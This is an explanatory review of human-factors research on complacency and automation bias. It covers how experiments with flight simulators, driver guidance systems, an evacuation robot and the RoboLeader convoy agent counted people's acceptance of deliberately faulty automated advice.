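# Acceptance of Faulty Automated Recommendations as a Measure of Complacency

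## What is complacency in people who monitor automation?

In research on how people work with machines, complacency means checking an automated system less than the situation calls for, and so possibly missing its failures. The term comes from aviation. By 1976, NASA's incident-reporting system had a category for complacency, which the coding manual described as self-satisfaction based on an "unjustified assumption" that the system was working properly. Psychologists later studied it in the laboratory, mostly using simulated cockpits and process plants.

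In air traffic control, a computer may predict that two aircraft will pass too close to each other and recommend that one of them climb. The controller can accept or refuse the advice. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes simulations in which Fitri Trapsilawati gave such an aid to 48 people with air traffic control experience. The aid was always right for several blocks of traffic. Then it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring the aircraft into conflict with another one, and the participants became less successful at keeping aircraft apart. Their radar showed the traffic from above, which made it hard to follow heights. The half who also had a side view coped much better with the first bad recommendation.

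Reliability is the share of a system's recommendations that are right. Verification means looking up the independent information that would show whether a recommendation is right, in this case the heights of the surrounding aircraft. A controller who stops looking up heights because the aid has been right all morning is complacent. Automation bias is when the controller follows the recommendation to climb instead of weighing the evidence. Both descriptions can fit the same person at the same moment, which causes much of the disagreement over the terms.

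An experimenter can set the situation up deliberately by giving a faulty recommendation, which is advice that the experimenter has made wrong and that the participant has the information to refuse. Accepting it is an incorrect acceptance, and refusing correct advice is an incorrect rejection. If participants lack that information, their acceptance is weak evidence about how carefully they were checking. Controllers without the side view, for example, were unlikely to see that the climb was dangerous.

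Definitions of complacency differ from paper to paper, but Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviewing the field in 2010, found three parts that recur. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, restate them:

- a person is monitoring an automated system;
- the person monitors it less often than some standard requires;
- performance suffers because of it.

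The last two parts of the definition each raise a problem. To judge that someone looks "less often than some standard requires", we need to know how often would have been enough. And if performance has to suffer, then strictly, a person who never looks at a gauge is not complacent until the gauge goes wrong. Some researchers go further and infer complacency only where an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular because it makes the supposed effect part of the definition of the cause. The alternative is to compare how often people look with how often they ideally would, which requires a record of how often they looked.

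### Counting missed failures

For a long time, researchers mostly studied complacency through the errors people made. Later studies followed the pattern of an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, in which 40 people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the main part of the experiment, with 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report to the US Navy.

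Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, while automation monitored four temperature and pressure meters. When a pointer shifted from its normal position, the automation usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. On some faults it did nothing, and the green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press the right key. The score was the share of these failures that the participant caught.

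Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the experimenters varied how many of them the automation handled. "Reliability" here meant the share of faults that the automation caught, since it gave no recommendations. For half of the participants, the number caught was the same in every block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between the two levels from block to block. The experimenters told all participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the meters were automated. But they also said that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and deal with whatever it missed.

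The groups with constant and varying reliability did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block, but they did in each of the eleven blocks that followed. After the fourth block, participants whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of its failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters shut the automation off for the last twenty minutes, so participants had to handle every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still did not reach the varying group's level.

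Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several dull explanations. Both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates when they practised by hand, so the constant group was able to do the task. Reaction times did not differ, so nobody was trading accuracy for speed. Joystick and fuel performance did not differ either, so the vigilant group had not bought its detections by neglecting the other jobs. (The same finding is a little awkward for the common view that complacent people shift their attention to their manual tasks. If the constant group did so, the manual tasks show no gain from it.)

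The experimenters were more surprised that 87.5% and 56.25% reliability produced the same result as long as each stayed constant. People watched automation that missed seven faults in every block no more closely than automation that missed two. Later summaries sometimes omit this detail. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency in the experiment as greatest when reliability was both high and constant, but the 1992 report found that only constancy mattered within the range it tested. The report draws its explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that unchanging experience then strengthens that view. Such a view is less likely to become fixed when the automation's reliability keeps changing.

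In the 1993 paper, participants detected failures poorly only when other tasks competed for their attention, a condition that has shaped the field since. When watching the meters was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied. This is a good reason to think of complacency as arising from the interaction of person, machine and workload, and to be cautious about any experiment in which participants have only one task.

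### Counting accepted advice

A missed failure is an omission error, in which the person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. Acting on wrong automated advice is a commission error. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier use both terms in their research. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives a fuller definition of a commission error that covers two cases. People may follow a directive without verifying it against other information, or they may follow it although other information contradicts it. In the second case, they may have seen the contradicting information and believed the automation anyway.

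An omission error leaves less room for that second possibility. In the 1993 experiment, the automation gave no signal, no question appeared on the screen, and a participant who was not looking at the meters let the ten seconds run out. A recommendation, by contrast, presents a decision and an answer at the same time, so a person who accepts it has at least noticed that a decision was due, but may not have checked the answer.

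Skitka tested both kinds of failure in one experiment. Eighty students worked through simulated flights with a joystick, a map and a set of gauges, and half of them had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

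The missed events can be compared with the results of a group that had no aid, and that group almost never missed them. No such group can exist for the wrong directives, because people without an aid receive no directives to follow. A count of accepted errors needs a different comparison, such as the same person's responses to good advice or another version of the same aid. Skitka treated the 3.92 as a descriptive baseline and called what it described automation bias. Skitka distinguished this from complacency, using that word for a general slackness that people would show with or without a machine. The three-part definition uses the word in a different sense.

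Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguished the two terms most explicitly, holding that wrong advice triggers automation bias while missing advice reveals complacency. An earlier experiment from the same group had covered only missing advice. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) removed a diagnostic aid just as a fault struck a simulated plant, and participants' diagnosis suffered badly. Instructions meant to make some participants more attentive had comparatively little effect.

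The 2015 experiment compared losing an automated decision aid with receiving wrong advice from it. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process. A control group worked unaided, while the others had an aid that performed perfectly for several trials, long enough for them to come to depend on it, and then failed once without warning. The aid became unavailable to one group and gave another group wrong advice. Earlier comparisons of missing and wrong advice had confounded the kind of error with how much people expected it. This experiment avoided that problem because the failure followed a perfect record, so neither group had reason to expect it.

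While the aid worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported less workload. All three measures got worse when it failed. When the aid stopped giving advice, people took longer and lost some accuracy, which Wickens and colleagues interpreted as a sign of some complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The researchers concluded that wrong advice is more dangerous than missing advice and that an aid should indicate when its confidence is low.

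The result is plausible, and part of it follows almost directly from the set-up. People have to work out their own answer slowly when the aid is absent, but are given an incorrect one when it is wrong. For that reason alone, two people who had checked the plant equally little beforehand could differ considerably in accuracy. The gap between the groups therefore measures the influence of a ready-made answer and does not by itself show that the groups monitored differently.

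Attempts to reduce omission and commission errors give better support for treating them separately. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others only heard that failures might happen. Experiencing missed alarms made people check the alarms more and commit fewer omission errors, but it did not change their checking of the diagnoses or their commission errors. Skitka found the reverse pattern in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Teaching them about both kinds of error lowered the number of wrong directives they followed, from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. Just telling them that they must verify every directive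 did not reliably help. These are small studies of different tasks, but together they suggest that a person can watch for problems the automation misses and still accept its wrong advice, or the reverse.

### Why the label "complacency" persists

As Wickens and colleagues use the terms, a count of incorrect acceptances measures automation bias. Many authors call it complacency instead, with some justification. The three-part definition does not specify what kind of failure must follow from poor monitoring, and Merritt and colleagues list commission errors among the possible results, along with omission errors and late responses. Reading a recommendation without checking the facts behind it is a way of monitoring too little. Bahner and colleagues describe complacency towards a diagnosis, and they report it separately from the commission errors that may result.

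Even researchers who have drawn the distinction do not always keep to it. Wickens's 2021 talk defines complacency as failing to monitor an otherwise reliable system, and illustrates it with a simulated robotic arm. Participants had training and six trials with correct guidance, but on the seventh the computer had the wrong coordinates and its guidance line led the arm into a table. The talk calls the failure to catch this error complacency, although the guidance was present but wrong. The proximity warning also failed on that trial, so participants faced both bad advice and a missing alarm, and their failure can hardly be classified under one term alone.

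The convoy experiments, in which people approved or refused a software agent's route changes, have been described in terms of both automation bias and complacency. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) titled their paper *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, while Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used "Automation-Induced Complacency" in the subtitle of their Army technical report, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. An incorrect acceptance is the same event under either term. Whether to call it complacency depends on whether the person looked at the evidence before accepting, and determining that requires a direct record of what they checked.

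## What happens when drivers are given wrong directions?

More than twenty years before the convoy experiments, transport researchers deliberately gave drivers wrong directions. In-car guidance systems were new, and engineers wanted to know how many mistakes drivers would tolerate; they were not studying complacency. In an experiment that appears in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998), B. H. Kantowitz, R. J. Hanowski and S. C. Kantowitz asked how reliable traffic information must be for drivers to trust and accept it.

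Most of this work therefore measured trust, usually with a rating scale, or compliance, which means doing what the system advises. Neither is the same as complacency, because a driver can check a direction carefully before following it, or distrust a device and follow it anyway for lack of a better option.

### Making the advice worse in secret

Peter Bonsall, of the University of Leeds, and T. Parry built an early simulator of this kind, called IGOR. It ran on a portable computer and reduced driving to choosing a road at each junction (Bonsall, 1992, *Research Methods for the Study of Driver Response*). The user made several journeys through an invented network. At every junction, the screen showed the layout from above, including any congestion visible on the roads leading out, and recommended an exit. This was normally the quickest way to the destination, but the program sometimes substituted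 a worse one without notice. By January 1992, more than 700 people in four European countries had taken part.

Bonsall and Parry graded the advice on a scale rather than as right or wrong. According to the Federal Highway Administration report, they divided the shortest possible journey time on the advised route by the shortest possible time on any route. Perfect advice scores 1, and advice that leads to a 12-minute journey when 10 minutes was possible scores 1.2. People accepted advice less often as its quality fell and as they got to know the network. However, because the city was invented, they were learning the roads and the device at the same time, and it is hard to say whether familiarity with the roads or with the device made them choosier.

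The IGOR users were clearly checking the advice against other evidence. Bonsall and Joint (1991), in *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, list some of the outside evidence that affected compliance: whether the advised road led towards the destination, whether it was free of congestion, and what other drivers were doing. Abdel-Aty, Vaughn and colleagues (1993), in *Impact of ATIS on Drivers' Decisions and Route Choice*, a review of the early research, report that people became better at telling good advice from bad as they approached their destination. Accepting a wrong turn near the end of a journey is therefore stronger evidence of complacency than accepting one near the start, because the error was easier to recognise.

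Bonsall also saw that compliance alone does not measure the effect of advice, because some drivers who take the recommended road would have taken it anyway. The effect is the difference between what drivers did with the advice and what they would have done without it. IGOR journeys were short enough for each person to make some with guidance and some without. Drivers without guidance still have to choose a road, so the experimenter can count how often they choose the bad one, a comparison that Skitka's cockpit experiment lacked.

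However, IGOR was a very easy test of monitoring. Users could take as long as they liked at each junction and had none of the competing tasks that seemed necessary for complacency in Parasuraman's flight simulation.

### The Battelle experiment

Kantowitz and colleagues used more realistic equipment, the Battelle Route Guidance Simulator. One of its two linked computers played video of the road as seen through a windscreen, and the other showed a map on a touch screen. Drivers used the map to ask about traffic on any stretch of road and to choose where to go next. Every trip covered seven stretches, and there were 33 possible routes. Drivers had to ask about a stretch before entering it, and they could not change a choice once they had confirmed it.

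The 48 participants all knew Seattle. Each made two trips there, from the city centre to a shopping mall in Bellevue, and two in "New City", an invented place with the same road layout turned by 90 degrees and video from other roads in the region. Every traffic report was correct on the first two trips. On the last two, one group received wrong reports for two of the seven stretches of road (71% accuracy) and the other group for four (43%). Some errors were harmful (heavy traffic reported as light) and others were harmless (light traffic reported as heavy).

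Drivers began each trip with a potential bonus of $15. They lost between 5 cents and $2.14 for each stretch that was not on the best route, and half of the remaining bonus whenever they ran into heavy traffic.

The system in this experiment reported traffic but did not recommend a road, so Kantowitz and colleagues had to infer acceptance from the money lost, how closely drivers kept to a route they had marked on a paper map beforehand, and how often they asked for information. After each stretch, drivers also rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 100. Earlier research on industrial plants had suggested that operators leave a job to automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise do it by hand, so the researchers treated trust minus self-confidence as a sign of acceptance.

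Trust fell when a report turned out to be wrong and recovered when later reports were right. The recovery was not always complete, and it was weaker in the group that received more errors. Whether an error had done any harm made little difference: average trust was 68.8 for harmful errors and 71.3 for harmless ones, which was not a statistically significant gap. In the 43% group, self-confidence overtook trust on the last two trips. The researchers concluded that drivers would put up with information that was 71% accurate but not with 43%, and they advised designers to stay above 71%. (They had tested nothing in between.)

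Even when every report was correct, drivers lost more money on average in Seattle, which they knew, than in the unfamiliar New City ($10.34 versus $8.67). They asked for information about equally often in both cities, so they seem to have had the facts but made less use of them in Seattle. Kantowitz and colleagues suggested that people in a familiar place rely on their own idea of where the traffic usually is. A count of accepted errors would not detect this mistake, which was to discount correct information.

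The other indirect measures are harder to interpret. Drivers kept to 64.6% of their planned route when the information was accurate and 47.5% when it was not. Leaving a planned route could mean obeying a report or trying to escape trouble caused by an earlier one. Losses rose sharply with inaccurate information, but the errors came at fixed points in the trip whichever route the driver took, so careful driving could not have avoided them all.

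The number of queries looks more promising, since it records how often drivers sought information. Drivers made an average of 34.8 queries per trip when the reports were inaccurate, compared with 27.3 when they were accurate. Asking more questions was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it wasn't verification, because the drivers were asking the same system that had just misled them.

### Distrusting a guide and following it anyway

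In another driving simulator, twenty people took directions either from a person on a mobile phone or from an in-car display, and the directions were 100%, 80% or 60% accurate. At first they trusted the display more than the person. As the directions got worse, they trusted both less and made more driving errors. But they made the most errors in a control condition in which the aid presented a telemarketing survey instead of navigation help. If poor directions are better than none, a driver who keeps using them after noticing mistakes may be making a sensible choice.

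Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, tried to change how reliable people believed a navigation aid was. Forty-one students played ambulance drivers who had to collect three patients and return to hospital. They first spent twelve minutes studying the best route on maps and in pictures of the turnings. Each then drove the route twice with a spoken navigation aid. Before one drive they heard that the aid was 75% reliable, and before the other that it was 95% reliable. The aid's fourth direction departed from the route they had learned.

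The stated reliability had no significant effect on speed, time, distance or success in collecting the patients. The order of the runs mattered much more. Fifteen drivers ran out of time on the first run and six on the second, and the average time fell from 551 to 442 seconds. Kennedy and colleagues think the drivers discovered on the first run that the aid was poor, and on the second soon ignored it and drove from memory, even if they had just heard that it was 95% reliable. That is plausible, although people also tend to be faster the second time they use any simulator.

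Kennedy and colleagues had predicted that drivers would comply more with an aid they believed to be more reliable, but they report only overall measures of the drive, not how many drivers followed the fourth direction. A driver who obeyed the aid and took a detour could finish in the same time as one who hesitated at a junction. The researchers warned that behavioural measures of trust are convenient to collect but "not comprehensively informative". The warning applies at least as strongly to complacency, because finishing time is a less direct measure of complacency than of trust.

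Experiments with guide robots distinguished reported trust from behaviour more clearly. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes experiments in which people recruited online looked for the exit of a virtual maze and could choose to have a robot guide them. In one version, participants earned up to a dollar extra for getting out quickly. After the robot had guided them badly, they tended to report less trust in it, but many chose it again for a second maze. Their comments suggested that they considered a bad guide better than no guide. In another version, participants had to escape an emergency in time for their character to survive. The share who chose to follow the robot fell by half after one failure, compared with a fall of 30% in the bonus version, and the drop roughly matched the drop in reported trust.

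### The robot in the smoke

The researchers then staged the emergency in a real building and got a very different result. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room. Georgia Tech's account of the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the procedure. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It led some participants straight to the meeting room, but with others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the participants filled in a survey and read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs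 marked the way they had come in.

All 26 participants counted in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The technology news site Ubergizmo (2016) reported that the experiment started with 30 people, but two never left the room and the researchers excluded two others for unrelated reasons.

Further small trials made the robot look worse. In some, it stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others, it pointed during the emergency towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants began to question the robot when it made an obvious error during the emergency, but some still went towards the dark room, and most did not leave the way they came in. Across all the trials, Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot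 fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette gave a slightly different total, saying that 37 of 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit.

The researchers were unsure how to explain this behavior, and it may not have been complacency. At the time, they suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. Two years later, Wagner and colleagues considered several other explanations. Most participants said that they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but they may have thought that getting lost on the way to a meeting had no bearing on its ability to lead an evacuation. They also may not have felt at risk. Some attributed the smoke to the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but did not think that they were in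 immediate danger.

Surveys afterwards gave the strongest reason to doubt that participants followed the robot out of trust. Many had not noticed the exit sign and had attended almost entirely to the robot. People in emergencies often become passive and accept directions, and these participants may not have realised that they had a choice. Wagner and colleagues hold that trusting someone requires being able to do otherwise, so they doubted whether the situation involved trust at all. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant that they trusted it, but the researchers thought they were reasoning backwards from what they had just done.

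Not noticing the sign fits the definition of complacency as a failure to look at available evidence, but it fits equally well with the smoke, noise and brightly lit robot in the doorway having taken up all of a person's attention. Choosing between these explanations would have required knowing how much people looked around when the same alarm went off without a robot present.

### Could people have known?

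Drivers in the Battelle simulator could not have detected a wrong report in time by checking it. They discovered the error by watching the video of the road they had already chosen, when they could no longer change their choice. From local knowledge, they could know what Seattle traffic was usually like, but not what the simulator was about to show. Their trust therefore fell in response to errors that the experiment showed them, whereas the danger of complacency is that people don't notice the error.

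The ambulance drivers had studied the route, so they were better able to recognise a departure from it. But the unfamiliar route also led to the patients, so following it was hardly a mistake. Following the robot in the main evacuation experiment was not clearly a mistake either. It pointed to an actual exit, and the hallway people had entered by was full of smoke, so a careful person who weighed both ways out might have followed the robot. The robot's advice was plainly wrong only when it directed people to a blocked dark room, and very few people were given that advice.

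An earlier experiment, by Kennedy and Bliss (2013), was a fairer test because the advice was definitely wrong and the evidence against it was in plain view. The later convoy experiments had similar requirements. A navigation aid gave drivers five correct directions and then directed them to make an illegal left turn. Clear signs at the junction prohibited the turn, yet 79.5% of drivers made it. Of those who turned, 72.7% said they did so because of the device, or about 58% of all drivers. The paper's title refers to "inattentional blindness", the failure to see something visible because attention is elsewhere. However, the turn alone doesn't show whether a driver missed the signs or read them and trusted the device instead.

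## How do the convoy experiments count complacency, and what did they find?

In the convoy experiments, the evidence against a wrong recommendation came in a text message, which participants had to read when it arrived and remember when the recommendation appeared. The recommendations came from RoboLeader, a software agent that the US Army Research Laboratory developed to help one soldier manage a team of robots. The soldier gives RoboLeader a goal, and it plans the routes and commands the robots.

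Earlier RoboLeader experiments had shown mixed benefits. In 2010, Jessie Chen and colleagues found that people finished missions sooner with RoboLeader but spotted no more targets. In 2013, Wright, Chen and two others varied how much RoboLeader did by itself. More automation did not always improve people's performance or awareness of the situation, and some results got worse at the highest level. Wright (2016) reports in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* that the extra help reduced the workload only of people who rated themselves good at controlling their attention.

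Wright and colleagues could not tell from these results why participants had not done better. Participants may have formed a fixed view of the agent too early, as Langer had argued, or favoured its advice over their own judgement. Or they may have realised that they did not know enough to overrule it, which would be a sensible reason to defer. To address this last possibility, the convoy experiments, which used a modified version of the 2013 simulation, gave all participants enough information to route the convoy correctly without RoboLeader.

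Four publications draw on the same two experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Wright and colleagues presented results from the first experiment at a conference in 2016. Wright's doctoral dissertation of the same year and the 2017 Army report cover both experiments, and a journal article followed in 2020.

### Supervising the convoy

The first experiment used data from 60 people recruited at the University of Central Florida, with an average age of 21. They received $15 an hour or course credit, so they had no money riding on each decision, unlike the drivers in the Battelle simulator. After an hour and a half of training and a test that required a score of 90%, each person ran three missions of about half an hour. (Seventy-six people had signed up. Most of the others left because the equipment failed, but three fell asleep, and the analysis excludes them although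 they were arguably the least vigilant people in the study.)

Each participant travelled in a simulated manned vehicle, accompanied by an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. A 22-inch screen showed a map with the planned route, a window for RoboLeader's messages, another for messages from command, and camera views from the vehicles. Participants searched the camera views for threats and clicked on any they found. Unarmed civilians and friendly soldiers also appeared, to make the search harder. Each click played a camera shutter sound, but participants did not learn whether they had clicked on a real threat.

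Meanwhile, a message from either command or RoboLeader arrived about every 30 seconds. Participants had to ignore command's messages to other units and answer its questions, 18 in each mission. Six were about things the convoy had passed, such as the number of dump trucks, six were about why the convoy was on its current route, and six were about how safe that route would be.

Icons on the map marked possible hazards on the planned route, including roadside bombs, snipers and dense fog. When the convoy approached one, RoboLeader recommended a different route, and the participant accepted or refused. Each mission included six recommendations, four right and two wrong, for a reliability of about 67%. Participants knew that RoboLeader was not completely reliable.

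### One faulty recommendation

Suppose the map shows dense fog on the planned route. Before the convoy gets there, command reports that the fog has cleared. RoboLeader then recommends a detour because of the fog. The participant should reject the detour and keep the convoy on the planned route.

Participants could know more than the agent because RoboLeader relied on reports from various sources, and Wright designed the task so that the participant's information could be more recent. Command sent 12 updates in each mission, two of which gave the participant reason to overrule RoboLeader. To use either one, the participant had to notice it among the other messages, connect it with the right stretch of road and remember it. A participant who accepted the detour may have failed at any of these steps, or may have remembered the update but assumed that RoboLeader had newer information.

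A participant in the first experiment could also have read and remembered every message and still accepted the route change as harmless. Participants knew nothing about the hazards on the alternative routes, but the experimenters had told them that each alternative was at least as safe as the original. Taken literally, this makes the detour around the vanished fog unnecessary but not dangerous. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that participants had "no strong reason to reject the route". The illegal left turn in Kennedy and Bliss's driving experiment was a clearer mistake.

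Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation by clicking a button. The simulation then paused until they made their choice. If they had not clicked in time, the convoy would have continued on its original route, just as if they had refused, but everyone always clicked in time.

The pause matters because complacency in Parasuraman's flight simulation appeared only when other tasks competed for people's attention. Participants in the convoy experiments were busy when command's updates arrived, which could have affected what they read and remembered. But while they were choosing, the convoy stood still, they had no new threats to look for, and they could take as long as they liked. The experiments therefore tested decisions made after a busy period, which are easier than decisions made while other tasks continue.

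### Three kinds of message

Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader's messages. The no-explanation group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a route change. The reason group also learned which hazard had prompted the recommendation, such as a possible roadside bomb. The reason-and-age group learned the hazard and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the report of it.

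The researchers describe these messages as different levels of access to the agent's reasoning, but in the first experiment the "reasoning" was just the name of a hazard. In the fog example, a participant who read that RoboLeader wanted to avoid fog had a reminder of command's update that the fog had gone. The no-explanation group could find the same hazard on the map, but had to connect it to the update without that reminder. Any benefit of the explanation may therefore have come from a timely reminder rather than a better understanding of how RoboLeader reached its recommendations.

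### How the scoring works

Each of the three missions included two faulty recommendations, so a participant could make 0 to 6 incorrect acceptances. The other 12 recommendations were correct, so incorrect rejections could range from 0 to 12. The total score was the number of right decisions out of 18. The researchers also recorded decision time, from RoboLeader's alert to the participant's choice.

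Wright and colleagues took incorrect acceptances as a sign of complacency and incorrect rejections as a sign of distrust or poor awareness of the situation. They used decision time to help separate complacency from ordinary mistakes, reasoning that a person who decides quickly has probably deliberated less.

A low number of incorrect acceptances is a good sign only if the person also accepts most of the correct recommendations, so the counts of incorrect acceptances and incorrect rejections should be read together. Someone who rejected every recommendation would make no incorrect acceptances, and so appear free of complacency, but would score only 6 out of 18. Accepting every recommendation would give a score of 12, despite six incorrect acceptances.

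### The first experiment: a reason helps

The reason group made far fewer incorrect acceptances than the other groups:

| Group (20 people each) | Mean incorrect acceptances (of 6) | People with none | People with all six | Mean incorrect rejections (of 12) | Mean total correct (of 18) | Mean trust rating (12–84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 2 | 6 | 0.85 | 14.10 | 58.55 |
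| Reason | 1.14 | 9 | 0 | 1.10 | 15.70 | 54.40 |
| Reason and age | 2.65 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 14.70 | 61.60 |

Giving people a reason reduced incorrect acceptances by about two-thirds, and adding the age of the report undid most of that improvement. Both differences were statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in incorrect rejections, so the reason group had not simply become suspicious of every recommendation. Based on the averages, people without an explanation accepted 54% of the faulty recommendations and 93% of the correct ones, while people given a reason accepted 19% and 91%. This is the best evidence in the convoy experiments that an explanation improved people's judgement.

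The differences in total score were smaller. The reason group's advantage over the no-explanation group fell just short of statistical significance, and its advantage over the reason-and-age group fell well short. Two-thirds of the recommendations were correct and almost everyone accepted most of those, so differences on the faulty ones are harder to see in the total score.

Individual participants also varied widely around these averages. Across the three groups, 17 people made no incorrect acceptances and eight accepted all six faulty recommendations. Wright and colleagues describe the no-explanation group's performance on these trials as no better than chance, since half of the group accepted more than three of the six. But six people in this group accepted all six, and if 20 people each tossed a coin six times, probably none would get six heads. Instead of guessing, some participants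 were probably accepting whatever RoboLeader recommended, while others judged at least some of the recommendations themselves.

The group average of 3.25 therefore does not mean that the typical participant was moderately complacent. It is also unclear why the participants who accepted every recommendation did so. They may never have looked at command's messages, or they may have decided early that a detour at least as safe as the original route was always worth taking.

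After the three missions, participants answered 12 questions about how much they trusted RoboLeader. The reason group had made the best decisions but gave the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than the reason-and-age group's. The no-explanation group's average was in between. The reason group also gave RoboLeader the lowest usability ratings. Wright and colleagues suggest that these participants had become more critical of RoboLeader. The reasons may have made its mistakes easier to notice, in which case lower trust was appropriate.

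### The second experiment: more information, more refusals

In the first experiment, participants decided whether to leave a road they knew something about for one they knew almost nothing about. The second experiment, with 60 new participants, showed hazards on both routes, so RoboLeader gave longer explanations. It listed the hazards and labelled each one's weight in the recommendation as high, medium or low. The reason-and-age group also saw how old each report was.

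This time, the explanations made no significant difference to incorrect acceptances. On average, people accepted 1.00 of the six faulty recommendations without an explanation, 0.90 with reasons and 1.50 with reasons and ages. Twenty-five people accepted none, and they were spread almost evenly across the groups. Nobody accepted all six, and only four people accepted more than three, most of them in the reason-and-age group.

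If incorrect acceptances were the only score, the no-explanation group would seem to have improved enormously, from an average of 3.25 in the first experiment to 1.00 in the second. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency even when the agent explains nothing. But incorrect rejections rose sharply as well, to averages of 3.75, 3.80 and 3.10 in the three groups. These acceptance rates, calculated from the averages, show both changes:

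| Group | Experiment 1: faulty accepted | Experiment 1: correct accepted | Experiment 2: faulty accepted | Experiment 2: correct accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54% | 93% | 17% | 69% |
| Reason | 19% | 91% | 15% | 68% |
| Reason and age | 44% | 94% | 25% | 74% |

People in the second experiment refused more faulty recommendations than people in the first, but they also refused more correct ones, turning down between a quarter and a third of them. Their total scores, 13.20, 13.30 and 13.40 out of 18, were no better than in the first experiment, and the reason group's score was significantly worse. Much of the drop in incorrect acceptances could therefore have come from a general tendency to refuse rather than from better judgement. Separating the two requires a different kind of scoring.

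Wright and colleagues offer a good explanation for this leaning. The map in the second experiment gave participants one piece of information about the original route and two about the alternative. The psychologist Eldar Shafir argued in 1993 that when people are deciding whether to reject an option, learning more about it can make them more likely to reject it. A participant who sees two hazards on the proposed detour and one on the current road has an obvious reason to stay on the current road, even if the hazards on the detour are minor and the one on the current road is a bomb. The researchers conclude that the low number of incorrect acceptances in the second experiment is not very informative by itself.

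That caution is hard to reconcile with their claim of strong evidence, and it is more convincing. The experiments differed in several ways. In the later one, participants saw more hazards, the explanations included weights, and the choice was between two known routes rather than a known and an unknown one. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to receive more or less information about the surroundings. The comparison shows that incorrect acceptances can fall sharply without people making more correct decisions overall, but it does not isolate the cause of the fall.

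In the second experiment, people who did worse on a test of working memory made more incorrect acceptances, although memory accounted for only about 8% of the variation between people. Some of these errors may have occurred because participants read the relevant information and then forgot it. In the first experiment, when participants had less to keep in mind, Wright and colleagues found no significant effect of working memory on refusing faulty recommendations.

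### Were quick decisions complacent ones?

Wright and colleagues expected explanations to slow people down, because there was more to think about. A quick decision from someone who had received an explanation would then suggest that the person had not thought about it much. In seconds, the average times for faulty recommendations were:

| Group | Experiment 1: accepting | Experiment 1: refusing | Experiment 2: accepting | Experiment 2: refusing |
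|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.04 | 7.47 | 12.17 | 10.84 |
| Reason | 6.09 | 7.49 | 14.37 | 11.25 |
| Reason and age | 7.90 | 8.14 | 12.39 | 12.52 |

In the first experiment, the reason group made the fewest incorrect acceptances but made them the fastest. The difference in speed between this group and the no-explanation group was statistically significant. The reason group was therefore the least complacent if we count errors, but the most complacent if we measure how quickly they were made. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the short times could indicate complacency, but elsewhere they take the explanation groups' better decisions, made without any slowing, as a sign that explanations helped. Both readings are reasonable, so we can't tell from a short time alone whether someone accepted a recommendation carelessly or found the decision easier.

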